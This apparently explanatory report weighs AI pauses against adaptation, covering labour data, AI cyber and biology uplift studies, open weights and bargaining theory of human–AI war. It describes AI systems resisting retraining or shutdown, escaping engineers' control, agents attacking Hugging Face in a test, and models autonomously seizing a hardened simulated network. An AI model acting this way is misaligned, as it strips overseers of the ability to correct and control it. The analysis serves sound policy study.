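Several modest measures can achieve a lot together, as a simplified calculation shows. The expected yearly damage from such emails is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the cost of each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the damage is $20 million. If AI makes the emails so easy to write that attempts rise to 4,000, the damage rises to $80 million. Halving both the success rate and the cost of each success would bring it back to $20 million, even though the criminals still have the AI.

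The calculation works because the harms are numerous and separate. It offers little reassurance about an event that could happen only once, such as AI systems permanently taking control of a country, because nobody could then apply the remedy. Bernardi and colleagues do discuss a gradual loss of control, much like the one in the passage Joy reprinted. They suggest limiting automation in critical roles, requiring human approval, and removing AI systems from positions where they do harm. These measures are easier to impose while people still have the authority to do so.

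Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, because they expect restrictions to weaken as training becomes cheaper. By one estimate, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If some developers eventually get around a ban, people will still need defences such as better hospitals, backup power and security training, so supporters of a ban have as much reason to want them as opponents do.

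Bernardi and colleagues describe societal adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Some of the necessary information is available before anyone builds a system, for example from reports of large training runs. Information about how people use AI and the harm it does mostly comes after release. A halt to AI development would prevent researchers from collecting this information about new systems, though they could keep collecting it from existing models.

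### What the assessments find

The broadest recent assessment is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The General Assembly created the panel of scientists and other experts from every region in 2025. The panel concluded that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand how AI is changing and to adapt their rules to it. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

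Even well-staffed governments depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee, because companies largely design their own safety tests and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, including laws, standards and ethical codes, but found that people rarely measure whether they work. It also remarked that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them, which suggests that governments lack people who can carry out the rules more than they lack rules.

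The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most risk management remained voluntary. It also found that adoption is uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Criminals abroad can use AI against people who have never used it, so low adoption doesn't make a country safe. AI may also work badly in the places that have had the least influence on it. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". More time would help correct these errors only if someone used it to collect Tigrinya text and improve the systems, and a carelessly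 written research ban might forbid the improvement.

Schools in richer countries are a good example of unreadiness because students started using AI without waiting for permission. In one European survey cited by the United Nations panel, 74% of secondary students expected AI to matter in their working lives, but only 44% thought their teachers were prepared for it. About half of the schools surveyed had rules on AI or a ban, while 31% of the students were already using it to produce complete answers.

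Health care is a more hopeful case, and it shows that much of readiness consists of ordinary services. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because a network of clinics was already there to treat the people it identified. The same software would achieve much less in a region without such clinics, however long the region had to prepare for AI specifically.

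These assessments are good evidence that institutions lag behind, but weaker evidence of how much harm will result. The UN panel's members broadly agreed with its conclusions, though not necessarily with every point, and they warned that most of the underlying studies come from rich countries and English-speaking users. *Navigating the uncharted*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that there are no reliable data on how and why people in different sectors use advanced AI, or to what effect. The institute also holds that the greatest risks of new technologies usually come from how people deploy them rather than from the technologies themselves. If that is true of AI, rules on release and use address the risk more directly than rules on research.

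In response to the panel's findings, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was calling for shared rules, and governments could follow his advice without stopping any research.

### What has happened to jobs

Unreadiness should be easiest to detect in employment, since payroll records are plentiful and surveys suggest that close to half of American workers use AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to follow a fixed group of firms together employing 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

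The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs when workers of all ages were counted together. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The reported gap a year earlier was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed many more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people. Where people mainly use it as an aid, employment has been flat or rising.

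This may be an early effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown AI to be the cause. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample, which leans towards big firms, than in national surveys. However, two popular alternative explanations, expensive borrowing and a slump in the technology industry, are less convincing because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and remains when they exclude technology companies.

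Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect and even its direction. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis, using American data up to 2024, found employment gains in sectors more exposed to AI, while Tucker found less hiring of people early in their careers, though some of this decline may have begun before ChatGPT. According to a review by SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, hiring of young workers exposed to AI fell in both Britain and the United States. Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages.

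The UN panel treats the contrast between Denmark and the United States as evidence that the same technology affects workers differently under different institutions. That would be encouraging, because a government could then protect workers without restricting AI. But the studies also differ in their data and methods, so it is not yet clear that Danish institutions explain the contrast.

For now, evidence from the labour market modestly supports the premise that societies are unready. The likely harm falls on younger, less experienced workers, and governments have familiar ways to help them, such as subsidies for hiring and training. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups could adapt most easily if they lost their jobs to AI, which could help governments target the money. A research restriction would be a poor remedy for the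 existing gap, because the models that may have caused it are already on sale. A restriction could at most stop better models from extending the gap to older and more experienced workers.

It is more troubling that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economists with monthly records on millions of workers still could not say whether AI had caused the most discussed change in the youth labour market. If identifying a problem takes that long, a government that waits for a clear answer will be designing policy for models that companies replaced long ago.

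### How quickly firms and lawmakers move

Firms adopt AI more slowly than individuals do. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, and by July 2026 more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week. The share of American firms that reported using AI in response to the same Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

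Lawmakers can be slower still. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024 and gave companies until August 2026 to meet most of its duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications. Days before that deadline, the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and businesses had lobbied for relief, so the postponement reflects both slow institutions and a political choice. Two years' notice was not enough. The postponement also delays the safeguards while the AI stays on the market, whereas supporters of a pause want to delay the AI until the safeguards are ready.

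### Preparing first or learning by use

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

AI can be at both stages at once. Chatbots are already entrenched, and a government that withdrew them tomorrow would disrupt offices, schools and hospitals, but AI that can run a company or a laboratory without supervision hardly exists yet. A pause would keep that later AI at the stage where it is easy to change, but would not solve the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of knowledge about what such AI does. Amodei made a similar criticism of the 2023 pause letter.

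Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. His reasoning supports caution about publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo. It also supports orders that expire, like those in the FRONTIER Act, over a permanent ban. A long ban creates its own entrenched interests, such as a large enforcement agency, and the researchers it sends into other careers may not come back.

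The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about learning by use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting those products adopted across the economy. However fast invention moves, a bank or hospital has to retrain staff, reorganize work and satisfy regulators before it can hand important tasks to AI. This slows adoption and gives people time to notice problems.

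Factories had electric power decades before it made them clearly more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines around electric motors. They could hardly have worked out the best layout in advance, and a long ban on motors would have delayed both what they learned and the benefits. Road safety developed in a similar way. Pedestrian collisions in Britain rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns that nobody would have designed before there was traffic.

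Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation, or attempts to limit who has powerful AI. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They also fear that relying on these limits would make society fragile, because a single leak could defeat the policy. Both have contributed to mainstream work on AI risk. Narayanan was a senior adviser on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group.

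Societies could learn to manage cars by using them because road accidents are frequent and each one is small relative to society as a whole. Many of AI's harms are similar, including fraud, bad medical advice and lost entry-level jobs. But an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be an irreversible disaster, so societies could not rely on repeated experience to improve their response.

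Banks and hospitals adopt AI slowly, but AI developers adopt their own models at once and use them to build better ones, so slow adoption may not act as a natural brake there either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were in a company's internal test, which needed no customer's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive about how fast AI will change a typical workplace, but it is much less reassuring about AI laboratories, where research restrictions would apply.

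People can also learn from using AI without exposing everybody to it. A 2025 trial in Türkiye involved nearly a thousand secondary school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version, which gave hints and step-by-step guidance, did 127% better. On a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, apparently because they had practised getting answers without learning the method. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

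A school authority could not easily have predicted all this, but finding it out did not require a whole generation of students to use chatbots first. Trials like this are a good reason to release AI in stages, and they can only be run if the AI is available to test.

### Whether people use the time they gain

Computer security offers the clearest case of people using extra time well. In April 2026 AI companies gave only selected organisations access to new models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. Within weeks the models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that April, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

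Mozilla's engineers could do this because they had the model before most attackers did. If a research ban had prevented the model from being built, the flaws would have remained, unknown to both attackers and defenders. The case therefore supports delaying a model's wide release after it is built, but it does not directly support delaying research. Organisations outside the selected group got no head start, and a fix protects only those who install it, which is discouraging for the many Australian government bodies that had not met basic requirements.

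People can sometimes prepare for AI that doesn't exist yet. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to strengthen important systems because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. They knew roughly what was coming and what would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that it is difficult to prepare for unknown kinds of incidents, and treats work on today's AI cyberthreats as preparation for the next generation.

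In other cases, people had time to act and did not use it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A 2019 article cited by Gandhi and colleagues reported that Australia's military health command had not run a course on chemical and biological incidents since 2012. Australia had a national plan for such incidents from 2018, but the Covid pandemic still revealed gaps. Officials could see the value of training doctors for an attack without knowing anything about AI, yet they left part of that work undone during years when no AI could have helped an attacker much.

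These cases differ in more than the amount of time. Mozilla had a list of specific bugs, engineers assigned to fix them, and good reason to expect attackers to find the same flaws soon. Anthropic's security staff were in a similar position during the company's six-week delay. The Australian officials had no such deadline. A pause could weaken the incentive to prepare, because a health minister with a limited budget has less reason to spend it on defending against AI-assisted attacks if Congress and the Chinese government have promised that the dangerous models won't arrive.

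Supporters of slower progress can reasonably reply that slowing down helps even if institutions work no faster. Suppose a regulator needs three years to understand and adapt to each new generation of AI. If a generation arrives every year, the regulator is two generations behind after three years and four behind after six. If one arrives every three years, the regulator keeps up. This assumes that the regulator keeps working at its usual speed and can learn from each generation as it arrives. The argument favours a steady limit on pace, such as Amodei's waiting period or the SAFE AI Act, over a complete halt after which development resumes at full speed.

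Some people also argue for resilience on competitive grounds. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) reasons that damaging AI incidents may become permanent. A country's net gain from AI would then be its benefits minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A government that wants to win a race with China could accept this argument and fund better defences without slowing its laboratories.

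The evidence on readiness supports some delays better than others. A short wait before release, during which named defenders test a model and fix the flaws it exposes, has worked at least once. A longer pause would be easier to defend if the law listed the preparations that would end it, such as training inspectors, screening DNA orders and bringing government bodies up to security standards. Otherwise, a ten-year halt could end with the same posts still unfilled.

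## Could lawful access to AI help people harm one another on a large scale?

Widely available AI could help a few people do a great deal of harm, and the evidence is strongest in computer security. A ban on access would reduce the danger only if it stopped the people who would misuse the AI. Misuse by individuals and small groups is a separate problem from AI agents acting on their own and from war between states.

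### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A government could have closed every physics department, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method, and nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

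He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

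- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need countries to cooperate.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

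Ordinary law enforcement relies heavily on the threat of punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them could destroy a city, arresting them afterwards would not help. The police would have to stop them beforehand. Bostrom describes an extreme way to do this, in which everyone wears a camera and microphone and AI monitors the recordings.

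A technology can be dangerous without being quite so easy to use. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim it is true. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he worries that planning around extreme cases produces bad policy. Tests of AI models now provide something close to such a series for hacking, but they measure what models can do rather than the harm Hanson asked about.

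### How the risk depends on who has access

Suppose *n* people can use a dangerous AI model, and each has the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one person does not cause a catastrophe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in ten million (10^-7), a million users create a yearly risk of about 9.5%, and ten thousand users create one of about 0.1%. On these figures, a law that cut the number of users by 99% would cut the risk by almost 99%.

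The numbers are only illustrative. For the chatbots now available to the public, *p* must be far lower, because more than a billion people use them every week and a probability of 10^-7 would mean about 100 catastrophes a year. Supporters of restriction are worried about more capable models, for which nobody knows *p*.

The calculation also treats all users as equally dangerous, which is a serious weakness. Suppose instead that only ten of the million users would attempt a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, much as before. If a ban removed 99% of users at random, it would probably remove all ten, and the average risk would again be about 0.1%. But if the ten are determined enough to steal access, buy it abroad or run their own copy, the risk stays at 9.6% even though 990,000 harmless people have lost access to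 the model.

Removing some of the dangerous users may not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from an "easy nukes" technology by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that we don't know how many such people a disaster would require. It might be one or thousands, with each power of ten about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, the chance that halving prevents the disaster is between 5% and 10%.

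### What the experiments have found

Applying the formula requires evidence about how much AI adds to what people could do without it. The most direct test is in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

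Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is only moderately reassuring. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. On the central estimate, taking AI away from novices would reduce their success on such a task by about 29% (1 − 1/1.4). The trial also used models from the middle of 2025, and its participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up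 a laboratory. It doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that AI models complete with an 80% success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two models released soon afterwards did substantially better than the trend.

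AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer Astra model succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

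AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for the argument about access. AISI nevertheless regards its result as a minimum, because a larger budget or human guidance could improve performance.

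The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The newspaper does not report whether the attackers obtained their AI lawfully. If they did not, the attacks do not support the premise that lawful access helps people harm one another on a large scale.

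People can also do harm by persuading others, for example to believe a lie or hand over money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

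The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, so a dishonest campaigner might lose little by using them. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

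However, the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot. AI persuasion could still matter in a close election or a large fraud, but these experiments don't show that it can control a population.

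### Whether attack or defence gains more

A model that can find a way into a network can help the network's owner as well as an attacker. AISI expects AI to strengthen both attackers and defenders, so wider access could make people safer or less safe, depending on which side gains more.

In computer security, how well AI protects defenders depends a lot on how quickly they act. Suppose defenders get a new model 60 days before attackers do and use it to find a flaw on the first day, and the software's maker needs 20 days to write a fix. A hospital that installs the fix within 10 days of its release is protected a month before attackers get the model. A hospital that takes 90 days is exposed for 50 days.

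After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice. Its recommendations, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, include dealing with flaws within hours, monitoring continuously, and taking old systems offline if nobody can update them. The centre acknowledged that none of this was new. It also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, which suggests that plenty of organisations have not yet followed this advice.

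Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that defenders have missed. But defenders can examine their own code openly and for as long as they like, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. If AI makes flaws easy to find, defenders of well-maintained software might eventually find most of them before attackers do. That is much less likely for abandoned software that is still in use, such as a program that runs a water pump.

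Defence is harder in biology than in software because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be updated. Researchers have to design and test a vaccine, and then factories and clinics have to make and deliver billions of doses, while the pathogen spreads by itself. An attacker also has to do difficult physical work, as the novices in the laboratory trial discovered, but may need to succeed only once. So AI that helped both sides equally could still make the world more dangerous. This is a good reason to limit help with dangerous biology more strictly than help with software security.

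Restricting access could itself create an imbalance in persuasion. If only governments and large companies had the most persuasive AI, small charities and opposition groups would find it harder to answer them. Equal access wouldn't completely solve this, because the companies that supply the models could still decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

### Why publishing a model's weights is irreversible

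A company that keeps a model's weights private can watch for suspicious use, close an account, or add a safeguard after discovering a new danger. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights, because it cannot find or update the copies on private computers. A later law could make possession illegal, but people willing to break the law could keep their copies.

People can adapt open-weight models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. These benefits are a reason to publish models that have proved fairly harmless, but they don't make it any easier to undo the release of a model that turns out to be harmful.

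Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on other models remain useful. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, the institute thinks that in 2027 open-weight models may be about as capable as the Astra models. If so, defenders have months to prepare, and many are not used to working that fast.

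Some models trail the frontier by more than others. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to be released, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models but better than GLM-5.2. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks.

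### A ban on public access and its alternatives

| Measure | How a dangerous user could get round it | Main cost to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on public access | Use an open-weight or foreign model, steal access, or join an organisation that still has it | The public loses the benefits, including help with defence |
| Identity checks | Pass the check or borrow someone else's account | Less privacy, and wrongful rejections |
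| Staged release | Wait for general release | Later access for everyone outside the first group |
| Refusals by the model | Disguise the request or remove the safeguard | The model also refuses some legitimate work |

Identity checks can reduce the risk more than a ban, even though a ban excludes more people. In the earlier example, ten dangerous people each had a 1% chance of success. If three of them got around a ban, the yearly risk would be about 3%. If identity checks stopped eight of the ten, it would be about 2%, and nearly all the harmless users would keep access to the model. The ban would do better if fewer dangerous people evaded it than passed the checks. Nobody has good figures for either measure, so legislators cannot assume that a ban would be more effective.

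Identity checks can't show what a person intends to do. They work best when few people need the dangerous ability and an employer or professional body can vouch for them. For biology, Bostrom similarly suggests screening people who work in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that customers don't need machines of their own. A closed-weight AI model already works much like that DNA service, because customers send requests to a company that can inspect them. Bostrom regards such measures as partial protection that delays the danger until the technology becomes easy enough for anyone to use.

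A model that refuses harmful requests can still serve the public for harmless ones, but a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Refusing all such requests leaves defenders without help, which is a reason to refuse them from the general public but give fuller access to organisations that have proved their identity. Staged release gives those organisations a head start like Mozilla's, but this helps little if another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model the following week.

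All four measures depend on someone controlling the model, so the decision to publish weights deserves more scrutiny than the decision to sell access. Requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights would directly address the step that can't be reversed, and would leave researchers free to continue their work. But the rule would not bind developers in other countries, so someone who thinks a single foreign release could be catastrophic will want an international limit on training such models.

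## Why might humans and AI systems fight instead of making a deal?

Humans and AI systems might fight if they disagreed about who would win, or if one side could not trust the other to keep a deal later, even though a deal would usually leave both better off. This danger comes from AI systems that pursue their own goals, not from people who use AI to harm one another. In this debate, an AI system "wants" something if it behaves as though that were its goal, whether or not the system is conscious.

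### Why war needs an explanation

Historians often explain a war by showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this does not answer the main question, which is why the two sides failed to agree on a peaceful division. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so such a division could have given each of them more.

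In Fearon's model, sides A and B dispute a stake worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. War costs A an amount *c*_A and costs B an amount *c*_B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, war is worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. Both therefore prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so such a deal exists as long as fighting would cause any loss.

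Suppose humans and an AI system dispute 100 units of computing power. Humans would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. Humans can therefore expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from war, and the AI can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Both sides would do better under any deal that gives humans between 60 and 80 units. A split of 70 to 30, for example, gives each side 10 more units than it could expect from fighting.

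The model assumes that the sides can divide the stake. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes often prevent a deal, because opponents can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or take turns holding the stake. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, presumably because the loser of a lottery could still choose to fight.

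Private information is a better explanation. If humans and the AI were each certain of victory, each would demand at least 90 of the 100 units, and no split could satisfy both. They could try to correct the mistake by talking, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. If Japan's leaders had announced how good their forces were before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win would have helped Russia stop them. Similarly, if an AI system showed engineers exactly how it could escape their control, they would fix the weakness.

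According to *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's theory, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and chance partly determines whether war breaks out in a particular case. The theory is more useful for working out what raises or lowers the danger of war than for predicting one.

### How a shift in power can cause a war

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. In this example, the dispute over 100 units recurs in three rounds. The winner of a war keeps everything that remains, and each side still loses 10 units by fighting. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first round, but the AI then improves and the humans' chance falls to 0.3.

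| What humans do | Calculation | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in round one | 0.7 × 300 − 10 | 200 |
| Wait | 100 + (200 − 130) | At most 170 |

The AI could expect 130 units from fighting in round two (0.7 × 200 − 10). It would not accept less, so humans could keep at most 70 of the last 200 units. Even if the AI gave them all the units from the first round, humans would do better by attacking at once.

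Both sides would prefer a binding deal to war. An immediate war is worth only 80 to the AI (0.3 × 300 − 10), so a deal that gave humans 210 of the 300 units and the AI 90 would leave each side 10 better off. But humans can receive only 100 units in the first round. The AI would have to let them have another 110 later and keep only 90, even though it could by then expect 130 from fighting. Humans can foresee this, so they attack, even if the AI is sincere when it makes the promise.

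Fearon stresses that the declining side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone. Fearon thinks this fear made war more likely in combination with other causes, but doubts that it produced the war by itself.

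Small changes to the example can restore peace. If the humans' chance fell only to 0.5, waiting could be worth as much as 210. Waiting could also be worth that much if their chance fell to 0.5 in round two and 0.3 in round three, so a gradual loss of power can be safer than a sudden loss of the same size. If humans lost 50 from war instead of 10, attacking would be worth only 160. If a third party could impose a penalty of more than 40 on the AI for breaking the deal, the AI would have no reason to break it. The first two changes keep the peace only if humans get close to the best terms available, which the model does not guarantee.

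### Why AI might make both problems worse

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that private information and commitment problems are both especially likely in such a conflict.

Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so neither side could learn from earlier battles. The fighting might be over data and control of the internet, and biological weapons might be useless against AI. Tests of AI models do little to help predict the outcome, because an exam score does not translate into a chance of winning a war.

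Uncertainty alone would not cause a war if both sides were uncertain in the same way. Goldstein suggests two reasons why their estimates of who would win would differ. AI systems may analyse evidence in ways unlike ours, and many people will assume an AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Someone who believes that would put the chance of human victory at 1 and see no reason to bargain. This overconfidence seems the stronger reason, since an AI trained on human writing may reason much as people do.

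Power could also shift unusually fast between humans and AI systems, because AI models sometimes gain abilities suddenly and recursive self-improvement could speed up their progress. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational opponents can often avoid fighting by bargaining when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are more worrying.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Goldstein sees a similar difficulty with an off-switch. Accepting one would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and giving one up would weaken humans.

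Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This might limit a war, but it would also give the AI a base, which might cause the kind of power shift he warns about. His proposals to measure AI abilities better and to cap their growth fit the theory better.

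### Whether legal rights for AI could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using private law to make peace more valuable. They start with a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack, meaning to disempower or destroy the other permanently, or to ignore the other. These payoffs illustrate it:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
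| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein think current law leads to this prisoner's dilemma because an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the AI can pursue those goals only by resisting.

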